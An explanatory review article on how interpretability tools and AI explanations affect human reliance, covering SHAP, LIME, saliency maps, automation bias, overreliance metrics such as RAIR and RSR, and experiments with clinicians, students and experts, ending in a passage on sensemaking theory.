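# Designing interpretability tools to support rather than override human judgment

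## Interpretability tools, automation bias and how reliance is measured

An interpretability tool is software that shows people how an AI model works or why it gave a particular output. These tools are usually used when a model makes a recommendation and a person decides, such as when a doctor reads a scan, a loan officer reviews an application, or a judge sets bail. The explanation is meant to help the person catch the model's mistakes. In experiments, however, people who saw an explanation often accepted wrong answers more readily than people who saw only the answer. Researchers have since proposed other designs. Judging whether they work requires knowing what the tools show, what mistakes people make with them, and exactly what the published numbers measure.

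A tool supports a person's judgment if the person still forms a view of their own, tests it against the evidence and could defend it to a colleague. It overrides that judgment if the person ends up passing on the model's answer, whatever the rules say about who decides. High accuracy does not settle which of these has happened. A doctor who signs off every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time will be right 95% of the time and will have judged nothing. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld make a similar point in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023): if explanations work by inducing blind trust, it is naive to think that the human is overseeing anything. (Researchers also say that a person "overrides" the AI when the person rejects its recommendation, which is more or less the opposite event.)

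### Kinds of explanation

A doctor, for example, might have to decide whether a patient with a shadow on the lung needs a biopsy. A classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, estimates a 70% probability of cancer from the scan and the patient's record.

Some models are readable by design. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

log odds of cancer = constant + f₁(size of shadow) + f₂(age) + f₃(years of smoking)

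The doctor can see where the curve for size rises and object if it makes no medical sense. Because the model consists of these curves, the explanation always matches how the prediction is made. However, the designer has to restrict how features combine, and this form works poorly for the raw pixels of a scan.

For a neural network that reads scans directly, designers usually add an explanation afterwards. One kind, a feature attribution, scores how much each input feature raised or lowered the prediction. LIME, a common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original data most. The weights of that linear model are the scores. They describe how the classifier behaves near this patient's data and may be wrong for another patient.

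SHAP, the other common method, is based on an idea from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one moves the prediction, and averages over every possible order. Suppose the classifier gives 10% with no information about the patient, 40% with only the size of the shadow, 20% with only the smoking history, and 70% with both. Size adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its score is 40. Smoking adds 10 or 30, so its score is 20. The two scores add up to 60 points, the difference between the starting 10% and this patient's 70%. With dozens of features there are too many orders to go through, so in practice the software estimates the average.

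A saliency map does something similar for images. It colours the regions of the scan that mattered most to the output, and the doctor sees a warm-coloured patch over the upper left lung.

Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the model's prediction. For example, the classifier would have predicted a benign growth if the shadow had been 6 millimetres wide instead of 14. A version that is easier to produce uses real patients. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) retrieves the most similar patient with a different predicted label and, for comparison, the most similar patient with the same one.

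Written rationales are a few sentences of prose arguing for the answer. They need the most caution, because the text may have no connection with how the classifier reached its output. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), which used hotel reviews, asked ChatGPT to explain in under 50 words why a review was genuine, or why it was deceptive. The prompt supplied the verdict, so swapping "genuine" and "deceptive" would presumably have produced an argument for the opposite one.

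Such a rationale can be plausible enough to convince people without being faithful to what the model actually did. Earlier work cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people given long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

These explanations also differ in scope. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which concern the whole model. The curves of an additive model are global, while a SHAP score and a heat map over one scan are local.

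Even a faithful explanation doesn't show whether the prediction is correct. Smoking still added 20 points to the classifier's prediction, even if the shadow turns out to be an old scar. To recognize that the prediction is wrong, the doctor has to use their own knowledge.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary information or one's own judgment. It produces errors of commission and errors of omission. A doctor makes an error of commission by ordering a biopsy because a classifier flagged a tumour, despite contrary evidence in the patient's record. An error of omission occurs when the classifier fails to flag a tumour and the doctor misses it too, having looked less carefully than they would have without the classifier.

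The idea of automation bias comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that automating most of a job leaves the operator with the parts nobody could automate, plus the tiring work of monitoring. She added that operators need more training because they lose the daily practice that maintains their skills. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the main ways people go wrong with automation, including misuse (relying on it too much) and disuse (ignoring it or switching it off when it would have helped).

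Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in the laboratory in the same decade. In one of their flight simulations, every pilot who got a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine shut it down. When interviewed about such an alert, the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced the engine to idle. People's own predictions are poor evidence of how they respond to automated warnings.

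Psychologists usually give three causes of automation bias. People prefer the option that takes the least thought, they believe machines analyze better than they do, and they make less effort when they share a task with a person or a machine. A long run of correct outputs strengthens the bias. An explanation might counter the first cause by giving the doctor something specific to check, but it might also reinforce the second by making the classifier seem more capable.

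Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term in 2015 for people's tendency to wrongly abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) add that people may also avoid a system because they are confident they can manage without it. A warning label that makes doctors more suspicious of all of a system's advice will reduce automation bias but increase aversion, so designers cannot tell from a single number whether the label helped.

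### Overreliance and under-reliance

Two numbers do better:

overreliance = wrong AI answers the person accepts ÷ all wrong AI answers

under-reliance = right AI answers the person rejects ÷ all right AI answers

Suppose a classifier labels 100 patients "cancer" or "no cancer" and is right about 80 of them. With one interpretability tool, the doctor accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. With a better tool, the doctor accepts 66 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones.

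| | First tool | Better tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overreliance | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% |
| Under-reliance | 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5% | 14 ÷ 80 = 17.5% |
| Doctor agrees with the AI | 84% | 74% |
| Doctor's final accuracy | 70 + 6 = 76% | 66 + 12 = 78% |
| AI alone | 80% | 80% |

(With only two answers, rejecting a wrong one automatically yields the right one. With five possible diagnoses the doctor could reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong answer, and the sum for accuracy would no longer hold.)

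The better tool cuts overreliance by 30 percentage points, but the AI alone would still be more accurate than the doctor and the AI together. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) explains the arithmetic. Each time the doctor rejects an AI answer, the pair gains a correct decision if the AI was wrong and loses one if it was right. The doctor therefore improves on the AI's accuracy only if more than half of the rejections are right. With both tools, fewer than half were right (6 of 16 with the first and 12 of 26 with the better one).

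Write *p* for the AI's accuracy, *o* for overreliance and *u* for under-reliance. The pair beats the AI alone only if

*p* × *u* < (1 − *p*) × (1 − *o*)

If the classifier's accuracy *p* is 80% and overreliance is 40%, under-reliance has to stay below 15% for complementary performance, where person and AI together do better than either alone. If the classifier's accuracy rises to 95%, the limit falls to about 3%. Complementary performance therefore gets harder to reach as models improve, even if the doctor's ability to spot errors stays the same.

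The better tool more than doubled the doctor's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but a drop in acceptance offset most of the resulting gain in accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues give the accuracy expected from somebody who accepts answers at random at a given rate. It is about 70% at the first tool's 84% acceptance rate and about 64% at the better tool's 74%. The doctor beat this baseline by some 6 points with the first tool and by nearly 14 with the better one.

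### Why agreement and trust say little

A simple and common measure of reliance is how often people accept the AI's answers. Schoeffer and colleagues show why this measure is so uninformative. Suppose an AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person accepts 7 of its answers, so agreement is 70%. If those are the 7 right answers, the person scores 100%. If the person accepts all 3 wrong answers and only 4 right ones, the score is 40%.

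Final accuracy can mislead too, since anything that makes people follow a mostly correct AI more often will raise it. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and people accept its advice 10 percentage points more often, regardless of whether it is right, their accuracy rises by 6 points. Something like this seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Adding written explanations raised the study's overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants rejected wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0%) as with them (37.7%), and the explanations' effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The researchers warn against interpreting the gain as better discernment.

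Asking people how much they trust the system is an even weaker measure of reliance, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues note that someone can distrust a bank adviser and still decide that the advice is the best option available. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on the AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed it (r = 0.425, or about 18% of the variation). People in the same study who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. A designer trying to maximise reported reliance might well make the evidence harder to find.

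### Recording the person's first answer

There is a gap in the two formulas above. The doctor accepted 14 wrong answers with the first tool, but nothing shows whether the classifier talked the doctor into them or the doctor would have made the same mistakes alone. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference matters ethically as well as statistically. Their remedy is to have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again, and to count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ. That yields two measures:

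relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong and switched to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right and held out against wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose the doctor, working alone, would have been right on 65 of the 100 patients. Of the 80 patients the classifier gets right, the doctor is initially right on 56 and wrong on 24, then switches to the right answer on 14 of those 24. RAIR is 14 ÷ 24, or 58%. Of the 20 the classifier gets wrong, the doctor starts with the same wrong answer on 11 and the right answer on 9, and keeps the right answer on 6 of those 9. RSR is 6 ÷ 9, or 67%. The final decisions are the same as in the first column of the table, with overreliance at 70%. That 70% represents 14 patients, but the doctor switched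 from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one on only 3 of them. On the other 11, the classifier confirmed an error the doctor had already made, which calls for a different remedy.

People can be fairly good at resisting bad AI advice but bad at taking good advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, participants who saw AI advice without explanations had an RSR of about 72% and an RAIR of about 30%.

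Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the person and the AI together outperforming either one alone. This definition is clear, but it is all or nothing, and both tools in the table would fail it despite the large difference between them. It also departs from the more common meaning, which is accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice because one can tell them apart. A person may become much better at telling them apart and still fail to outperform a strong AI.

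Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 experiments that measured it through behaviour. Ten assessed people by their final decisions alone, ten used RAIR and RSR or close relatives, and two used a third scheme based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Measures with the same name can also have different formulas. The over-reliance formula in the review's appendix divides the number of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones after seeing the AI's advice by the number of all initial disagreements. For the doctor above, that gives 3 ÷ 33, or 9%, while the formula used here gives 70%. Checking the denominators therefore helps when comparing over-reliance figures from two papers.

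The same review gives reasons for caution about the experiments. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most of the tasks had fixed right answers, unlike much of what a language model writes. Twenty studies also asked participants for a first answer before showing them the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no such step, and that people may cling to a first guess once they have committed to it, so asking for one can change the reliance being measured.

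### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

All these measures count decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much payoff people lose compared with a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information. This decision-maker sees the case, the human's first answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer has the better expected payoff. The baseline is the expected payoff from always following the human or always following the AI, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's expected payoff from choosing case by case. The difference between the two is the most that combining human and AI could gain.

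For the doctor with the first tool, the baseline is 80, the AI's own score. The doctor and the classifier initially disagree on 33 patients, and since there are only two possible answers, one of them is right each time. Somebody who always picked the right answer in these cases would score 56 + 33 = 89, which is an upper bound because it assumes the information is enough to resolve every disagreement. The doctor scored 76, 13 below that bound.

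Guo and colleagues split such a shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from siding with the classifier at the wrong rate, and discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it on the wrong patients. The doctor sided with the classifier in 17 of the 33 disagreements, and the ideal was 24. A person limited to 17 acceptances who placed them perfectly would score 82, so 7 of the 13 lost cases are reliance loss and 6 are discrimination loss. By this measure, the doctor relied on the AI too little, despite accepting 70% of its wrong answers. Guo and colleagues built their framework partly to deal with this sort of contradiction, in which a team does worse than the AI alone and the usual measures still point to over-reliance as the cause.

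The split changes how one reads older experiments. Guo and colleagues reanalysed three:

- In a hotel-review task by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, the AI was so far ahead that even the rational decision-maker gained little from the human answers. The experiment could hardly have found complementary performance.
- In a study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues with law-school admission questions, people did accept the AI's answers too often, as the original paper reported. But this cost them little. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong ones, so advice to "trust it a bit less" would have missed the problem.
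- In a study of re-arrest predictions by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people who recorded their own prediction first relied on the AI at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at picking the right cases.

The framework requires a known right answer and a recorded first answer, and it models the final decision as a choice between two recommendations, so it suits a biopsy better than a treatment plan.

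Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning to explanations. The software derives an explanation, such as a LIME score, a heat map or an example of a similar patient, from the patient's data and the model's prediction, so the explanation cannot contain information about the disease that those two lack. An ideal reasoner who already has both therefore gains nothing from it.

They illustrate this with a biopsy decision. A biopsy that finds disease has a value of 1, a needless biopsy has a value of 0, and waiting has a fixed value between them, set at 0.5. The physician should therefore perform the biopsy whenever the probability of disease exceeds 50%. In hospital data with chest X-rays, perfect use of the patient information raised the expected value by about 0.12 over a policy that ignored it, an improvement of roughly a quarter. The explanations alone offered a much smaller gain,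 with similar and contrasting patients offering more than LIME or SHAP scores.

The theorem assumes an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how scans relate to disease, and no doctor meets that standard. But it shows that an explanation of this kind can help only if it leads the doctor to draw more information from the scan and the record than they would have unaided. Guo and colleagues measure that effect as the difference in payoff between people who see the explanation and people who do not, and this difference can be negative.

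## When explanations lead people to accept wrong answers

An explanation can make people more accurate on the cases the AI gets right and less accurate on the cases it gets wrong. The two effects partly cancel in an overall accuracy score, so researchers who report only that score can miss both. Researchers have measured the effects separately in several experiments, and in most of them people who saw an explanation moved toward the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

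### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Early studies mostly reported that explanations helped. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) reviewed eight of those results and found that in every one the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together, so anything that made people defer more to the AI would have looked like an improvement. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with an AI that gave explanations, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

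Bansal and colleagues therefore recruited 1,626 people and gave them an AI that was only about as accurate as they were. In two of the tasks, participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and the AI got 84% of these right. The third task used the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, on which the AI scored 65%. Some participants saw the AI's answer and a confidence percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted passages in a review or a one- or two-sentence argument for an answer to a law-school question.

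In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people working alone on beer reviews were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Adding explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the other two. But when the researchers split the results by whether the AI was right, explaining its answer had made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, on both the beer reviews and the law-school questions.

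The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about those, highlighting raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues think participants may have learned to discount the AI's advice, because most could spot its mistakes unaided and everyone got feedback after each review.

Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, designed several forms of explanation from psychological principles and tested them on a version of the game Coloured Trails and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce errors caused by relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them. People also finished faster and were often more accurate overall. These results would fit with explanations making people quicker to accept answers that were mostly right, but the explanations may simply have made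 the task easier.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, in which 457 clinicians in 13 US states evaluated cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Highlighting the part of the chest X-ray that the model relied on did little to restore the lost accuracy, even though highlighting the wrong part ought to reveal the model's mistake. The problem here was less that explanations reduced accuracy further than that they failed to protect clinicians from the model's errors.

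### Rationales written by language models

Most of those explanations were highlights. A language model can write a whole paragraph of reasons, and it can do so for any answer.

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students in China 15 prescribing problems each, with five drugs to choose from. The students first estimated the probability that each drug was right, with the five estimates adding up to 100%. They then saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time, and estimated the probabilities again. About half of the students also saw the model's medical reasoning.

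The explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Weighted by how often each happened, the net gain was 3.3 points. But a net gain is easy to achieve, because if the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would raise average accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time. The students had also averaged only 62% on a test without the AI, so simply deferring to it more would have raised their scores.

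Explanations were worst for students who knew more than their classmates but were suitably unsure of themselves. With explanations, these students gained 3.6 points when the AI was right and lost 12.4 points when it was wrong, a small net loss at the AI's actual accuracy. Students who knew little and felt certain gained the most.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 community screeners) screened 48 early-stage innovations. They worked with no AI, with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the proposals came from a 2024 global health competition run by MIT Solve. Four human experts supplied the benchmark, so a "wrong"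 decision here means one that this panel disagreed with, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's summary of the results, reports that evaluators without AI made the same choice as the AI 54% of the time. With AI advice, agreement rose to roughly 75%, whether or not the advice included a rationale. The recommendation alone also brought evaluators' decisions closer to the expert panel's. Adding a rationale did not, because evaluators who read one were especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, and so turned down substantially more proposals that the panel wanted to advance.

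*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the researchers as finding "higher compliance" with rationales, which seems slightly inconsistent with the two figures of roughly 75%. If both accounts are right, the extra compliance was small overall and concentrated in the rejections. The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the greater weight people give to negative information. A rejection is also easy to justify, because it commits nobody to spending money and the rationale gives the evaluator an argument for it.

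### Anchoring on the AI's answer

In that experiment, most of the rise in agreement came from the recommendation alone. One possible reason is anchoring, where people start from an answer they have seen and adjust too little. Anchoring can happen even when the recommendation comes without an explanation, so removing explanations would not eliminate it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI's estimates affected the judgments of 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimates in view. This percentage determines whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, and the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. The AI was a working model,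 very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

In a statistical model of the second estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Leaving aside the model's constant term, an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up near 29%, on the other side of the threshold. Giving advice nearly half the weight can be sensible if the advice is good, but the experts also moved toward the AI's estimate when it was poor, though less strongly.

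In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and giving up a right answer in 38. The study counts those 38 cases as automation bias, a rate of 7%. This is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it cannot be compared with overreliance measured as a share of the AI's wrong answers. No group made both estimates without AI, so some of the 38 switches may be ordinary inconsistency.

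Although the switches that crossed the threshold did more harm than good, the experts' average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. The countdown raised the weight experts gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. It did not make automation bias more frequent, but the average error in those cases grew from 19 to 28 points, which could be chance because each group had only 19 cases. All the experts also saw explanations (example images and markings on the detected cells), so the study cannot show how much of the AI's influence came from them.

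People can keep trusting an AI's label even when their own experience contradicts it. In two 2026 experiments, 223 physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had classified as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The classification was wrong, since every patient was equally sensitive. The physicians saw the outcome of each treatment, which gave them the feedback they needed to catch the mistake. The medicine worked moderately well for everyone in the first experiment and did nothing in the second. The physicians generally kept trusting the classification in both, and in the second they also failed to realise that the medicine was useless.

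### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may also treat the mere existence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Khanna and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked students to predict, before each recommendation appeared, how much it would sharpen their beliefs. Students in the groups with explanations expected to learn more, by 3.3 points on average. They had not yet read the explanation, so its wording could not have influenced them, though after the first few problems they knew what the explanations were like.

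After seeing the advice, the students changed their beliefs too much. The AI was 73% accurate, but they treated it as if it were 88% accurate when an explained recommendation was correct and 79% accurate when it was wrong. On the problems the AI got wrong, explanations lowered the students' performance by 3.1 points when it named a single drug and by 6.6 points when it offered its top two drugs with percentages, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues suspect that the percentages made students doubtful and the explanations then removed that doubt.

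### Fluent wording

Khanna and colleagues think students accepted wrong answers in large part because the explanations were fluent. People who are unsure of an answer tend to hedge and stumble, and listeners notice. GPT-4o wrote equally smooth medical prose for the right drug and the wrong one. This account is plausible, but every student who got an explanation got a fluent one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the reasons given.

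The law-school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment come a little closer to isolating the effect of fluency. One of the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, including arguments for the wrong answers, and matched them in tone and length. Participants who read a good-looking argument for a wrong answer did worse than those who saw only a confidence percentage. An argument for a wrong answer can therefore mislead people even if no language model wrote it, as long as it looks as good as an argument for a right answer. To isolate fluency fully, researchers would have to present the same reasons in both polished and clumsy prose.

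A rationale can also contain false evidence. Bihorac describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in which one patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and cited an electromyogram that the physicians had never received. The researchers had planted the error. All 44 physicians in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those who could consult partly flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who could consult accurate advice. Because every physician took the course, the trial can't show how much it helped, but it did not fully protect them from flawed advice.

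Clinical experience may help more. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice more than experienced doctors did. One of the researchers suggested that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, but for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence." Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that pathologists with more years of practice shifted their judgments less toward the AI's. These findings may be consistent with the heavy losses among the better students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, who knew more than their classmates but had little practical experience. Data scientists also misread interpretability tools, despite their technical knowledge of AI.

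### Skipping the explanation

All of this assumes that people read the explanation. When Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI, 42% mentioned using its explanations. Only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning, and 9% to skim the text faster.

Some people avoid explanations on purpose. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. An AI flagged some borrowers as riskier than others. Participants could look at the AI's reasons, which might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating, but they often chose not to. They skipped the explanation most often when their bonuses depended on repayment.

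These lending officers had a financial reason to follow the AI and perhaps a moral reason to avoid knowing why it made its recommendations. A better-written explanation would not help them, because the problem was not that they anchored too strongly or were swayed by good prose. Other people may skip explanations only because checking takes effort, and an easier check might help them.

### Experts who adopted an AI agent's choices

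Many professional decisions have no single right answer, so researchers cannot measure overreliance in the strict sense. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such decisions in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistics of working out what causes what) to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to expand or end a programme. The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options. Before each participant began, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and participants did not know about the coin flip.

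Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Many had already taken a side, and they were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other side than when it agreed with them. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on the four choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

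Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Asking people to defend their decisions may therefore not show whether a tool supported or overrode their judgment. The experts who repeated the agent's arguments could defend their decisions, but the agent would have made the opposite arguments if the coin had landed the other way. Because the agent argued its case to everyone, the study cannot separate the effect of its arguments from that of its preference.

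The participants' choices were defensible, and the agent seems to have improved the technical work. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. It also reports the researchers' concern that if many teams use one model with the same default preferences, their independent analyses will agree for reasons unrelated to the data.

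### Experiments in which explanations helped

In some settings, ignoring good advice does more harm than following bad advice. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a randomised trial from *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on 50 head scans. They worked without AI, with an AI's prediction, or with both a prediction and annotations on the scan. The researchers set the AI's advice to be right in 80% of cases. Rejecting correct advice did more net damage to diagnostic performance than accepting wrong advice, and clinicians tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain.

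This may be partly because the advice was right for four out of every five scans, which gave clinicians four times as many chances to reject good advice as to follow bad advice. The finding still matters, because most useful medical AI would be right at least that often.

Clinicians' odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct, annotated AI advice as with no AI. For a clinician who is right 80% of the time unaided, that would mean being right about 88% of the time. This is good evidence for correct advice with annotations, but weaker evidence for the annotations themselves, because the comparison is with no AI and excludes cases where the AI was wrong. Clinicians rated annotated predictions as more useful than plain ones but did not read the scans significantly faster, possibly because they spent time checking the annotations.

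Explanations have helped laypeople as well. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an experiment in which non-experts judged whether a mole was cancerous. Similar images, heat maps and written reasons from a language model all raised their accuracy, mostly by helping them recognise harmless moles. That could spare many people an unnecessary appointment, but we can infer less from it about whether they would catch a cancer that the AI missed.

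Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations should be shown selectively. They estimate that always showing them captures 52% of the benefit that perfect use would bring, whereas showing them only when the AI's confidence is in its top 15% would capture 70%. They calculated this from their data using assumed costs for diagnostic errors, and have not tested such a system on students or doctors. It would also leave people without an explanation when the AI's confidence is lowest, which is when they might most want to know why it gave its answer.

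## How people make sense of a model, and where tools get in the way

Most of the experiments so far gave people one case and one AI answer at a time. People who build, buy or audit a model need to work out how it behaves in general, whether its data are sound and whether anyone should use it, often with no recommendation to accept or reject. Researchers call this sensemaking, which means fitting what you observe into an account you can act on. Theories of sensemaking suggest several reasons why an explanation that is faithful to the model can still leave people with a poor understanding of it.

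### Weick's seven properties

Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, studied how people in organisations respond to surprises. He argued that people act, look back at what they did, and settle on a story that lets them carry on, rarely collecting the facts before they reach a conclusion. They look for such a story most when something contradicts their expectations, so a person who sees nothing odd in a model's output may never examine it.

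Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) applied Weick's theory of sensemaking to machine learning in *Sensible AI*. They think designers have focused too much on the explanation and too little on the person reading it. They drew a prediction from each of the seven properties of sensemaking that Weick listed.

| Property | Weick's idea | Prediction about explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | People interpret events in ways that protect their view of themselves | Given several explanations, people adopt the one that suits their self-image |
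| Social context | People reason with an audience in mind, even an imagined one | An explanation works better in some social settings than in others |
| Retrospection | People find meaning by looking back on what they did or thought | Explanations do harm if people see them before they have reflected |
| Enactment | People's actions create part of the situation they then interpret | The order in which people see explanations changes what they conclude |
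| Ongoing activity | People are always in the middle of something, and interruptions stir emotions | The emotion an interruption causes changes what people take from an explanation |
| Extracted cues | People build a whole picture from a few details | Highlighting different parts of an explanation produces different understandings |
| Plausibility over accuracy | People want a story that is good enough to act on | Once people have a plausible explanation, they stop looking for the accurate one |

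Kaur and colleagues offered these predictions as a research agenda and illustrated them with invented users. Two of them, on identity and ongoing activity, are still best treated as proposals. In the identity example, a social media site removes a woman's anti-vaccination post. The site's explanation lists several factors, including her earlier flagged posts and her predicted political affiliation, but she focuses on the affiliation and doesn't consider the rest. In the ongoing activity example, a police officer is writing a report that defends a crime-prediction model's choices. Posts expressing outrage about an arrest interrupt the officer, who then writes about the model's failures. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) cites research in which explanations could threaten people's sense of identity, depending partly on how autonomous they made the AI seem. That research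 concerns how people react to an explanation, while the identity prediction concerns which explanation they choose.

There is some suggestive evidence for social context and enactment. Kaur and colleagues describe a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that was trained on US data and had problems in Thailand. Many clinics there had no dedicated room for photographing eyes, and patients who expected to wait weeks for a result might not have planned for a same-day referral to a distant specialist. Explaining the prediction would have solved neither problem. The best hint for enactment comes from a fairness tool (discussed below) whose users complained that they had to adjust its settings before they understood the basic display.

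Retrospection is easier to test, because researchers only have to vary whether people answer before or after they see the AI's output. Such experiments have had mixed results. Kaur and colleagues illustrate the worry with a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays but relies partly on the markers that show left and right on the image. A heat map would highlight these markers along with parts of the lungs. A radiologist who had first thought about what should matter might notice the problem, while one who went straight to the heat map might see the lungs highlighted and look no further. Cheng and Houben (2026) make a similar argument about groups in *Who's Sense is This?*, though they don't test it. They argue that an AI that offers insights while people's own ideas are still vague may fix their attention on one perspective.

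The last two predictions, about cues and plausibility, are closest to the experiments on model builders described below. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) also starts from Weick but treats plausibility and usefulness as design goals, on the grounds that decision-makers need an account that guides action. This seems reasonable when the model is right, but when it is wrong, a plausible story leads people to the wrong action, as GPT-4o's smooth prose did with the medical students.

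### Data/Frame theory

In Weick's account, people mostly make sense of events after they happen. *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (2026) contrasts this with Brenda Dervin's view that sensemaking is a deliberate response to a gap in one's understanding. A data scientist investigating a strange prediction is closer to Dervin's description.

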